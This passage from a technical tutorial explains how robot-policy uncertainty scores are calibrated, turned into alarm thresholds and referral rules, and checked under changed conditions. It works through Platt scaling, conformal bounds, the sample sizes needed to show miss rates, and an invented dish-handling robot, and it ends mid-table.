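Every method improved both calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) over simply asking. But for GPT-4V, listing several options gave a lower ECE than reviewing the answer (0.17 against 0.21) and also a lower AUROC (0.73 against 0.76). For STEVE, step-by-step reasoning and planning first had the same ECE but different AUROCs. In a separate comparison, confidence in what the agent saw had the highest AUROC (0.79), while averaging all its confidence statements gave the lowest ECE (0.18). The choice of method therefore depends on whether calibration or discrimination matters more.

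Each entry in the table is based on only 150 attempts, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little. GPT-4V is also several generations old, and current agents may do much better. ECE and AUROC can favor different methods, and this pattern is more likely to last than the values themselves.

### Turning disagreement into a probability

A researcher can convert an unbounded score, such as velocity-field disagreement, into a probability by recording the outcomes of runs not used to train the policy or the score, then fitting a curve from score to probability of success. Platt scaling works here too, with the uncertainty score in place of c and a negative α. With α = −0.8 and β = 2, disagreement scores of 0, 2.5 and 5 become success probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12%.

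Huang and colleagues use Platt scaling in VLAConf. Their raw score comes from a network trained to predict coin flips. Each step of each successful demonstration gets its own random list of +1s and −1s. The network gives similar steps about the same output, so for a situation that occurs n times it learns the average of n random lists. As n grows, the positive and negative values cancel out more, and the mean squared value of the output is about 1/n. A situation seen once scores about 1, and one seen 100 times scores about 0.01. The Platt curve has two constants, so a few runs with known outcomes can be enough to fit it.

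If the relation doesn't follow an S-shape, an alternative is isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as uncertainty rises. Suppose the researcher sorts 50 runs from lowest to highest disagreement and splits them into five groups of ten, with 9, 7, 8, 4 and 2 successes. Because the third group has more successes than the second, the method merges the two, and the predicted chances of success become 90%, 75%, 75%, 40% and 20%. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data. If all ten runs in the last group had failed, it would predict a 0% chance of success, which ten runs can't justify.

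The calibration test has to use different runs from those used for fitting. Isotonic regression gives each merged group of runs its observed success rate, so its ECE on the fitting runs is zero even if the score is random.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can fix a bad ranking. Platt scaling with a negative α keeps the runs in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, and isotonic regression can change the ranking only by adding ties. If the score is unrelated to failure, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and every run gets about the same predicted probability of success.

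Improving the ranking takes new information or new training. In *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026), OpenVLA's token confidence predicted failure on LIBERO-10 with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Godwin then trained the policy to be more confident in successful runs than in failed runs of the same task, using pairs of moments from similar points in the two runs. AUROC rose to 0.73, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple linear predictor that left the policy unchanged reached 0.64, and the test was too small to establish that the retrained policy ranked failures better. The training rewarded only the correct order, so the new confidence would still need a calibration curve to give a probability of success.

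A single curve also can't correct opposite errors in different tasks. If runs with a disagreement of 3 succeed 90% of the time at closing the drawer and 50% of the time at stacking cups, a curve fitted to equal numbers of both will predict 70% for each. Fitting a separate curve to each task would solve this for tasks with enough runs, but a new task has none. Differences between robots can be even larger. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on simulated LIBERO runs of OpenVLA and applied it to the real WidowX arm. Its AUROC there was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting a 50% chance of success.

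## Thresholds, alarms and requests for help

A robot acts on an uncertainty score by comparing it with a threshold and stopping, raising an alarm or asking for help when the score is higher. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. The right setting depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with an unnecessary interruption, which neither a correlation nor an AUROC measures.

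### When stopping is worth it

Let p be the chance that the run will fail, C_miss the cost of a failure that the robot doesn't prevent, and C_false the cost of stopping a run that would have succeeded. Continuing costs p · C_miss on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) · C_false. The robot should therefore stop if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a dropped bowl means 19 minutes of cleaning, a needless stop wastes one minute and a justified stop wastes none, the robot should stop whenever the chance of failure is above 1/20, or 5%. If the bowl is empty and unbreakable, and a drop also wastes only one minute, the threshold rises to 50%. If every stop takes a minute of someone's time, justified or not, the threshold for the 19-minute drop is 1/19, or about 5.3%.

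The rule needs a calibrated probability. For a raw score, one can instead try several thresholds on runs with known outcomes and compare the average cost per run. With f for the share of runs that fail:

cost = f · (1 − recall) · C_miss + (1 − f) · false-alarm rate · C_false

Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its runs. A low threshold catches 90% of the failures but interrupts 40% of the successful runs, while a high threshold catches 60% of the failures and interrupts 10% of the successful runs. The table shows the average time lost per run, in minutes, if a false alarm wastes one minute.

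| | A missed failure costs 19 minutes | A missed failure costs 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| High threshold | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| No alarm at all | 1.90 | 0.20 |

Both columns use the same score and policy, but the better threshold differs. When failures do little harm, the low threshold is worse than having no alarm.

### A threshold from successful runs only

Failed runs are expensive to collect on a real robot, so many detectors set their threshold using only successful runs. Römer and colleagues set the threshold for velocity-field disagreement (VFD) this way. During a run, they recompute the score each time the policy generates a new movement. To save time, they follow only the acting policy's path from noise to movement and compare the two copies at four of the ten steps.

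The threshold is computed from 20 successful runs of each task, or 10 on the real robot. It is the 0.9 quantile of the highest scores from each run. In a new run, the alarm goes off the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past scores to limit future error rates. It requires exchangeability, meaning the new successful run could equally well have come at any place in the sequence of calibration runs. Its maximum is then equally likely to have any rank among the 21. It exceeds the 19th-lowest calibration value only if it is the highest or second highest, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. The standard conformal method uses this 19th value to keep false alarms below 10%. Many programs place a plain 0.9 quantile close to the 18th value, where the false alarm probability is 3/21, or 14%.

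This limit applies to false alarms on successful runs, not to missed failures, because the calculation never uses a failed run. If the score were one random number per run, the same procedure would still hold false alarms to 9.5%, but it would catch only 9.5% of failures. A score that is always lower in failed runs than in successful ones could catch no failures and still satisfy the guarantee.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, prove a similar bound for their earlier detector, FIPER. It raises an alarm only if its scores for the unfamiliarity of recent observations and the entropy of the planned movements are both too high. Its thresholds change during a run because the scores are often lowest at the start. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds can't produce more false alarms than using either score alone, so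 the bound still holds, but it also can't catch more failures than either score would with the same thresholds.

### What 20 calibration runs can guarantee

The 9.5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 20 runs that someone might have collected. A robot has one set and one threshold, so its actual rate may be quite different. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n maximums, the false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. The table uses the standard conformal threshold for a 10% limit.

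| Successful calibration runs | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest maximum | 9.1% | 0.3% to 31% |
| 20 | 2nd highest | 9.5% | 1.2% to 25% |
| 100 | 10th highest | 9.9% | 4.9% to 16% |
| 400 | 40th highest | 10.0% | 7.2% to 13% |

With 20 runs, one team's detector might almost never interrupt a good run, while another team following the same procedure might get one that interrupts a quarter of them. If the threshold is the 18th-lowest value instead, the false-alarm rate ranges from 3% to 32%. Even if the threshold is the highest of the 20 maximums, one can be only 88% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Being 99% sure takes at least 44 successful runs.

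Published false-alarm rates show this kind of spread. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, VFD had a false-alarm rate of 11%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across ten training seeds. The beta distribution predicts a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points from the choice of calibration runs alone. On the real robot, Römer and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three sets of ten calibration runs. One baseline detector's false-alarm rate on the drawer task averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

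*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) computes the threshold from 32 random halves of the successful runs and averages the results, so that it depends less on a single calibration set. This makes the threshold steadier but adds no new runs. The paper also warns that robot data are correlated over time and that worn hardware or drifting sensors can break exchangeability. Using only the maximum score from each run addresses correlation within a run, but doesn't account for a gripper that has worn down since calibration.

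### How many failures the alarm catches

Römer and colleagues tested the VFD alarm in three environments. For LIBERO-Plus, they used altered versions of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. On the real robot, they added unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, to the background.

| | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 200 | 1,800 | 152 | – |
| Policy's success rate | 20% | 49% | 56% | – |
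| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Successes without an alarm | 89% | 66% | 87% | 81% |
| Failures caught | 38% | 92% | 60% | 63% |

The paper's main text reports an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 and a true negative rate (the share of successes without an alarm) of 81%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true negative rate and recall, so recall is 2 × 0.72 − 0.81 = 0.63. The appendix confirms this, reporting recall of 38%, 92% and 60% in the three environments, which averages 63%. The alarm therefore misses more than a third of failures on average.

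That average combines detectors that behave very differently. On Push-T, where nothing about the task changes, the alarm rarely interrupts a success but misses 62% of failures. On LIBERO-Plus, it catches nearly all failures but interrupts a third of successes, far more than the roughly 10% that the quantile was meant to allow. The calibration runs for LIBERO-Plus came from the unaltered tasks, so they were not exchangeable with the test runs.

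The share of failures the alarm caught also varied across the real tasks. It caught 86% when the robot placed a bowl on a plate, 64% when it stacked bowls and 30% when it put a Lego brick in a drawer. Each task had about 50 test runs and probably about 20 failures, so each percentage has a standard error of up to about 10 points. Even so, the alarm did clearly worse on the drawer task than on the plate task.

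Some failures may also be caught partly because their runs are longer, which gives the score more chances to cross the threshold. If 10% of successful runs cross it by chance, about 19% of runs twice as long would too.

The cost rule can change which detector looks best. Another detector, logpZO, flags observations unlike the training data. Its balanced accuracy on the real robot was 0.70, slightly below VFD's 0.73, and it caught 90% of failures but interrupted 51% of successes. With 44% of runs failing, VFD has the lower cost only if a missed failure costs less than about 1.6 times as much as a false alarm. Between about 1.6 and 6 times, logpZO has the lower cost. Above that, not running this policy at all would have the lowest cost. These figures are for one threshold per detector, and lowering VFD's threshold would let it catch more failures too.

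An alarm is also more useful if it comes early. Römer and colleagues therefore report timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for detecting a failure the later the alarm goes off. By this measure, VFD's average lead over logpZO shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.01, and logpZO scores higher on the real robot, 0.64 to 0.58. VFD's correct alarms on the real robot came, on average, after about half the duration of the longest run, when the robot may already have dropped the bowl.

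Using four copies of the policy instead of two raises VFD's balanced accuracy on the real robot from 0.73 to 0.78, but it also raises the time VFD adds to each movement from 89 to 251 milliseconds. The policy alone takes 170 milliseconds. Replacing the second copy with a noisy version of the first lowers balanced accuracy to 0.68 but adds only 29 milliseconds.

VFD's task-level correlation of 0.71 on SmolVLA could not have predicted these results, because it comes from first observations and averages over tasks, while the alarm depends on how high the score rises in a single run. Detectors can also rank differently by task-level correlation than by alarm accuracy. The entropy score ACE had a task-level correlation of only 0.31 on SmolVLA. With the same type of policy on LIBERO-Plus, its balanced accuracy was 0.75, close to VFD's 0.79, but on the real robot it was barely better than chance,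 at 0.54.

### Handing over the most uncertain tasks

In referral, a person has time to help with a fixed share of tasks, so the robot can hand over the most uncertain ones and do the rest itself. A referral curve shows how the combined success rate rises with the share of tasks handed over.

Yin and colleagues use such a curve to evaluate CURE, their uncertainty score for robot plans written by a language model. CURE combines three quantities:

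U = 1 − (1 − 0.6 · A) · p + 30 · D

Here A is the estimated ambiguity of the instruction, from 0 to 1, p is the predicted chance that the plan succeeds, and D measures how unfamiliar the task is. For a clear instruction with p = 0.9 and D = 0.001, U is 0.13. If the instruction is completely ambiguous, U rises to 0.67. A small network trained on earlier tasks with known outcomes predicts A and p.

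Their measure is the area under the curve of success rate against help rate, rescaled so that random referral scores 0 and perfect referral scores 1. It assumes that help always succeeds, so every curve ends at 100% success.

| Score | Kitchen: Spearman's ρ | Kitchen: area | Tabletop: Spearman's ρ | Tabletop: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the language model | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
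| Probability of the best option (KnowNo) | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Yes-or-no check for ambiguity | 0.433 | 0.371 | – | – |
| CURE without unfamiliarity | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.610 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.732 |

CURE does best on both measures, but they are less independent than they look. Let y be the robot's success rate. A randomly chosen failure ranks above a share of the successes equal to AUROC, and above half of the other failures. The area between the score's curve and the random one is therefore y(1 − y)(AUROC − ½). For a perfect ranking it is y(1 − y)/2, so the rescaled area is simply

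area = 2 · AUROC − 1

CURE's area of 0.534 in the kitchen corresponds to an AUROC of 0.77. For yes-or-no outcomes and scores without ties, Spearman's ρ equals this area times √(3y(1 − y)), where y is the success rate. With a success rate of 50%, CURE's tabletop area of 0.732 would give a ρ of 0.634, almost exactly the published 0.635. The match suggests that the study's code handled ties correctly, unlike the shortcut formula printed in the paper.

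When scores are tied, a higher Spearman correlation no longer guarantees a larger area. The ambiguity check gives only two values, which raises its Spearman correlation above that of CURE without unfamiliarity, although its area is much smaller. The area is more relevant for deciding whom to help first.

The comparison gives CURE two advantages. Its network was trained on task outcomes, while the language-model scores were not, and Yin and colleagues chose the weights 0.6 and 30 based on results in the kitchen. They also note that CURE needs separate training for each set of tasks and that its values still need to be calibrated against actual success rates.

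### When the helper fails too

Help doesn't always succeed, especially if the helper is another robot policy. Keller and colleagues therefore credit referral only with the success it adds. If the robot succeeds at condition i with probability pᵢ and the helper with probability sᵢ, referring that condition to the helper changes the probability of success by sᵢ − pᵢ. Four invented conditions illustrate this.

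| Condition | Robot | Helper | Actual gain | Gain if help always worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl hidden behind a box | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 points |
| Unusual wording of the instruction | 0% | 90% | 90 points | 100 points |
| Wet bowl that often slips | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 points |
| Ordinary scene | 100% | 90% | −10 points | 0 |

A perfect failure predictor would give the hidden bowl and the unusual wording the same score. But handing over the hidden bowl doesn't help, because the helper fails in the same way. Handing over the wet bowl doesn't help either, because bad luck affects both policies equally. Under the revised cost rule, referral is worthwhile only if (sᵢ − pᵢ) times the cost of a failure exceeds the cost of the help.

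Keller and colleagues' normalized area is again 0 for random referral, but it is now 1 for referral in order of the observed gains, including negative ones. In the first experiment, the helper had the same architecture as the robot's SmolVLA policy but learned from all the demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks. It succeeded in 78–81% of runs, compared with about 50% for the robot's policy even after ten rounds of further training.

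| Score | All tasks together | Within tasks, standard conditions | Within tasks, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-DEC | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| KV-CTX | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| VFD | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Generative uncertainty (GU) | 0.42 | 0.06 | – |
| Coverage reference | 0.52 | 0 by construction | – |
| Gain observed in one earlier run | – | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The first column averages the results before further training and after ten rounds, and the second uses only the later stage. Across all tasks, using the scores to decide when to ask the helper works well, but the coverage reference, which only counts each task's demonstrations, works at least as well. This is unsurprising because the helper's main advantage was that it had seen the tasks that the robot's policy had not. As the policy received demonstrations of those tasks, VFD's area fell from 0.65 to 0.31 and GU's from 0.65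 to 0.20.

Keller and colleagues also report what share of conditions the robot could keep while the combined success rate stays within two percentage points of the helper's. The robot could keep 30% with KV-DEC, 21% with VFD and 32% with the coverage reference. With VFD, it would therefore have to hand about four in five conditions to the helper.

Within tasks, the best score, KV-DEC, reached only 0.11 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20), and no other score had an interval entirely above zero. The maximum of 1 is out of reach because gains measured from three runs per condition depend heavily on chance. A fairer reference is to rank conditions by the gain in one run of each policy and test that ranking on the other two runs. This ranking reached 0.27, so KV-DEC did about 40% as well as a single trial of each policy.

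### Referral with altered conditions

The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the conditions. They ran each policy from ten starting positions per task, once without changes and once with each of 12 changes. They trained the helper on the same kinds of changes.

KV-DEC's within-task area rose to 0.46, which was 0.06 above VFD's (95% interval 0.03 to 0.10). All three scores did much better than the reference based on one earlier run, which reached 0.21. A single run is still a noisy guide, but a blacked-out camera or a strange instruction is visible before the robot moves.

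The helper improved success mainly under a few changes. When the wrist camera went black, the helper succeeded in 50% of runs and the original policy in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the helper succeeded in 58% of runs and the original policy in 13%. With synonyms for the objects, the rates were 68% and 27%. Moving the camera hurt both policies about equally, so recognizing this change brought little benefit. When the target object was partly hidden, the helper did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy.

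Overall, the helper succeeded in 71% of the altered runs and the original policy in 58%. Because this difference was small, KV-DEC could leave 76% of conditions to the original policy and stay within two points of the helper's success rate. The higher automated share is therefore due to a better robot policy as well as a better ranking.

This test favors referral because the helper had trained for exactly these changes. A person might handle a wider range of problems, but would take time to respond and would make different mistakes. The experiments also restart each attempt, so they don't show whether a helper could take over halfway, when the bowl is already slipping.

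### Asking a person to choose

A robot can also ask a specific question instead of handing over the whole task. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five options.

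Conformal prediction then determines which options the robot keeps. For each of N calibration scenarios with a known correct answer, the method records one minus the probability the model assigned to that answer. To keep the failure rate at or below ε, it sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and ε = 10%, this is the 361st number. If that number is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%.

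Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them 45% and 40%, both stay in the set, and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 85% and the metal one 8%, the robot goes ahead without asking. It also goes ahead if the model wrongly gives the metal bowl 85%. The calibration is meant to keep such cases below 10%.

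KnowNo calibrates on correct answers, so its guarantee limits wrong choices but not needless questions, whereas the VFD alarm calibrates on successful runs and limits needless stops but not missed failures. If the language model's probabilities are uninformative, KnowNo can still meet its guarantee by asking for help almost every time. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, it needed 10–24% less help than the comparison methods.

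The guarantee also depends on the calibration set, as it does for VFD. Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating to a stricter level. Under the beta distribution, 99% confidence of at least 90% correct choices requires calibrating for about 93% when there are 400 scenarios. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so harder requests can fail more often. If 80% of requests are easy and go wrong 5% of the time, while the other 20% go wrong 30% of the time, the overall failure rate is 10%.

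The steps in a plan are not independent, because each choice affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole plan as one data point and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. If the correct steps get 90%, 30% and 80%, the plan scores 30%. The resulting threshold covers the whole plan, but one difficult step can lower it for every step and make the robot ask for help more often.

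The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. If the robot chooses the right bowl but drops it, the task still fails. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes the language model for this kind of planning, keeps the same-distribution assumption and also scores a plan by its worst step.

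*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes that assumption for language models in general. It uses unlabeled prompts from the new setting to estimate how much they differ from the calibration examples, and gives more weight to the examples that resemble them. If the difference is large, the method may return larger sets of options, which the paper warns against reading as a sign that the model has become reliable. A robot that asks for help whenever more than one option remains would then ask more often.

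## Checks before a score is used for safety decisions

A good test result describes one policy under one set of conditions, and it may not hold after someone moves the camera or retrains the policy. It can also be weaker evidence than it seems if the test contained few failures.

### Changed conditions

Römer and colleagues also broke down SmolVLA's results on LIBERO-Plus by type of change. They set the threshold for the velocity-field disagreement (VFD) alarm using unaltered runs.

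| What changed | Policy's success rate | Failures caught | Successes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | – | – |
| Object layout | 64% | 86% | 23% |
| Lighting | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| Background | 55% | 94% | 40% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 91% | 35% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 94% | 34% |
| Camera viewpoint | 34% | 90% | 46% |
| Instruction | 6% | not tested | not tested |

The threshold should have stopped roughly 10% of successful runs, but it stopped two to five times as many. These figures average over ten tasks and three training seeds, so bad luck with the calibration runs can't explain the excess.

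The 10% limit on false alarms holds only if new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Moving the camera breaks this condition if the unfamiliar images raise the scores. Suppose each successful run's highest score follows a normal distribution, with the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean to give 10% false alarms. If a change raises all the scores by one standard deviation, 39% of successful runs cross the threshold. A rise of 1.2 standard deviations gives 47%, about the rate seen with the moved camera. A change that lowers the scores by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to 1%, but the alarm will miss more failures if the scores of failed runs drop too.

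Römer and colleagues left out reworded instructions because so few of those runs succeeded. They recorded 300 runs for each of the other changes. If they had done the same for reworded instructions, about 18 runs would have succeeded, which is too few to measure false alarms well, but about 282 would have failed, which is plenty to measure how often the alarm misses a failure. Without those runs, the alarm's miss rate is unknown for the most harmful change.

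One remedy is to include changed conditions in the detector's data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions to the data for the failure detector SAFE. They then tested the detector under further changes, including new objects and new tasks on a real robot. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over nine threshold settings.

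| | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Changed runs in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Changed runs in both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real robot, the original detector had a lower F1 score than flagging every run. Flagging every run can score well when many runs fail, because F1 doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left unflagged. Using runs from changed conditions for training helped more than using them for calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't treat runs from changed and unchanged conditions as exchangeable, so the usual limit on false alarms doesn't carry over to new conditions.

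A score can also work less well on new tasks. In one of *SAFE*'s simulated tests, a score based on the distance from stored successes and failures had an AUROC of 0.88 on tasks with stored runs and 0.53 on other tasks. The AUROC of the better version of SAFE fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful inputs

A score can detect a change very well even if the change does little harm. Keller and colleagues altered the robot's first observation and measured how well each score separated altered from unaltered scenes. KV-DEC, one of their distance scores, detected a single typo in the instruction with an AUROC of 0.97, although the typo was not in an object's name and didn't change the task. Replacing all the object names with synonyms gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.99 but cut the policy's success rate from 79% to 27%. A robot that used this score to stop at unfamiliar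 instructions would treat the two changes almost alike.

The opposite error, missing a change that lowers success, is more dangerous. KV-DEC was less sensitive to changes to the scene, some of which lowered success by about 40 percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.80 when another object stood next to the target and 0.66 when the target was rotated. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 10% of unaltered scenes would flag 46% of altered scenes at an AUROC of 0.80 and 24% at 0.66, so the robot would start without a warning in most altered scenes.

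A score for the whole observation can also miss a change that a narrower score detects. KV-CTX, the group's other main score, did not respond to a 3 cm error in the arm's reported position (AUROC 0.50). A score computed only from the arm's reported state detected the error every time.

A test under changed conditions needs the success rate for each change as well as the detection rate. It should also include a harmless change to check for false alarms. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, recolored the walls in their simulations for this purpose. On LIBERO-10, the policy failed in 27% of runs with recolored walls, compared with 26% before.

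### Retraining the policy

New training data can weaken a score's correlation with success even when the score's formula stays the same. In experiments by Keller and colleagues, ten rounds of new demonstrations lowered the correlation between ACE, an action entropy score, and the coverage reference from 0.64 to 0.21. ACE's −ρ with success fell from 0.72 to 0.15. The corresponding values for VFD were still 0.82 and 0.66. These are averages over only three training seeds, but ACE's correlation with success had apparently depended on a gap in the training data that the new demonstrations closed.

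Distance scores have a different problem. When developers add a demonstration and refit KV-CTX, its score for that demonstration's starting scene drops to about 0.001 or less by construction, even if the policy still fails the task.

Jadhav and colleagues fitted a failure predictor on runs of one task and tested it on another task, for which the robot used a different fine-tuned policy. Their data were 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. Average within-task AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54, though it stayed at 0.58 for π0. Because the task and the policy changed together, we can't tell from this experiment which caused the drop.

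Setting a new threshold doesn't repair a loss like this, because it leaves the order of the runs unchanged. Jadhav and colleagues instead refit the last layer of the predictor after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. In the first ten runs after a switch, the refitted and unchanged predictors both scored 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 the refitted one scored 0.71 and the unchanged one 0.51. The method also requires the outcome of each run, and if a robot stops at an alarm, there is no record of whether it would have failed.

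A separate rule adjusts the threshold. With scores between 0 and 1, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm. In simulation, the rule kept false alarms at 8% to 9% overall, but they rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The rule does not limit missed failures.

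### How many failures a miss rate needs

If an alarm misses a share m of all failures, the chance that it catches every one of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 5%, the test has to be long enough that an alarm with a miss rate of exactly 5% would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 failures with none missed. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes 29 failures, and showing one below 1% takes 299. Only failed runs count, so a better policy takes more runs to test. A policy that fails half the time produces 59 failures in about 118 runs, while one that fails 5% of the time needs about 1,180.

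A test that allows no misses also rejects many good alarms. One with a true miss rate of 1% will miss at least one of 59 failures 45% of the time. Allowing c misses requires the smallest n for which

Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n failures.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed | Chance that an alarm with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
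| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Researchers have to choose the row before the test. If they plan for 59 failures, see one miss and then extend the test to 93 failures, an alarm with a 5% miss rate passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The failures must also be independent. If they come in groups of three repeats from the same condition, and the alarm catches either all or none of each group, 59 failures provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

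Pooling different types of failure can hide misses among the rare ones. Suppose that 55 of the 59 failures are dropped bowls and four are collisions. Even if the alarm catches all 59, the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53% for collisions. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tests each type of failure separately, with 20 failed runs per type in simulation and 10 per type on a real robot. Although the whole test contains 320 failures, catching every one would only show that the miss rate for any one type is below 14% in simulation and below 26% on the real robot.

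If a robot goes into service only when the alarm passes for every type of failure, 59 failures of each type are enough, because an alarm that is inadequate for even one type has less than a 5% chance of passing. If the developers instead approve whichever types pass, and the alarm is inadequate for three types, there is a 14% chance that they approve at least one of those three. Reducing this chance below 5% takes 80 failures of each type.

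### Nine checks on one invented robot

The following checks arrange these points in sequence for a robot that handles dishes. Keller and colleagues recommend the comparison with a demonstration count, the test within tasks and the repetition under changed conditions. The order, pass marks and data are an original synthesis, not an official procedure, and passing the checks doesn't replace meeting the safety standards that apply to a particular robot.

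1. Define the harm and the decision. Harm here means a broken dish, either because the robot drops it or because the arm knocks it over. A run can complete its task and still be harmful. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives the example of a robot that damages the box it is supposed to close. The decision is whether to stop the arm and call a person. The operator accepts a miss rate below 5% for each type of breakage and wants to interrupt at most 20% of harmless runs. If nobody can name such limits, the process stops here, because no later result could count as a pass.

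The developers then run each of six tasks 200 times. Each run's score is its highest disagreement during the first eight seconds. No run ends and nothing breaks before then, so run length can't affect the comparison.

| Task | Demonstrations | Mean score | Runs with breakage | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 60 | 2 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Bowl into sink | 60 | 3 | 20 | 0.98 |
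| Cup onto shelf | 40 | 4 | 16 | 0.98 |
| Cup into rack | 40 | 5 | 40 | 0.97 |
| Plate onto stack | 20 | 7 | 60 | 0.98 |
| Glass onto tray | 20 | 8 | 70 | 0.55 |

2. Plot the data. Between the mean score and the share of runs without breakage, −ρ is 0.94 and −r is 0.97. The rule is to distrust these values if they come from two clusters or one extreme task. Here the tasks are spread fairly evenly, so the score passes.

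3. Compare with the coverage reference. The number of demonstrations alone gives a −ρ of 0.84. With six tasks, the difference from 0.94 could easily be chance. If the developers only wanted to choose which tasks to supervise, they would stop here and use the count. They want to stop individual runs, which the count can't help with, so they go on.

4. Test within tasks. For normal scores with equal spread, missing 5% of breakages while stopping 20% of harmless runs takes an AUROC of about 0.96. The rule is to drop any task whose 95% interval lies entirely below that value. For the glass task the interval is 0.47 to 0.63, so a person takes over that task. The task-level correlation gave no hint of this problem, because the glass task has both the highest mean score and the most breakages. The other five tasks pass.

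5. Check the probabilities, if the decision uses them. The developers first planned to stop whenever a fitted curve gave more than a 5% chance of breakage. Among 100 separate runs that the curve put at about 5%, 12 ended in breakage, with a 95% interval of 7% to 20%. The interval excludes 5%, so the probabilities fail. The developers drop them and use a threshold on the raw score.

6. Fix the threshold on separate data. In 1,000 new runs of the five remaining tasks, the robot breaks 140 dishes. The developers choose a threshold that catches 137 of these breakages and stops 150 of the 860 harmless runs, or 17%. If no threshold had met both of the operator's limits, they would have had to stop. The new runs must come from the robot itself. When *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* set thresholds from the human demonstrations instead, false alarms rose significantly.

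7. Measure misses and false alarms on fresh runs. The alarm is recorded but doesn't stop the arm, since otherwise nobody would know which runs would have ended in breakage. The developers use plastic dishes and count every drop or knock as a breakage, although plastic may slide differently from china. Knocks occur in only 4% of runs, so collecting 124 of them takes 3,100 runs, or about 52 hours at one minute each.

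| | Observed | Limit set in advance | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks missed | 2 of 124 | at most 2 | miss rate below 5.0% |
| Drops missed | 6 of 310 | at most 8 | miss rate below 3.8% |
| Harmless runs stopped | 480 of 2,666 (18%) | 20% | between 16.5% and 19.5% |

The alarm passes on all three counts. One more missed knock would have failed it.

8. Repeat under changed conditions. For each change, the developers continue until they have 59 breakages. None may be missed, and the limit for harmless runs stays at 20%. They count drops and knocks together to save time, so this test is weaker than the previous one.

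| Change | Breakages missed | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
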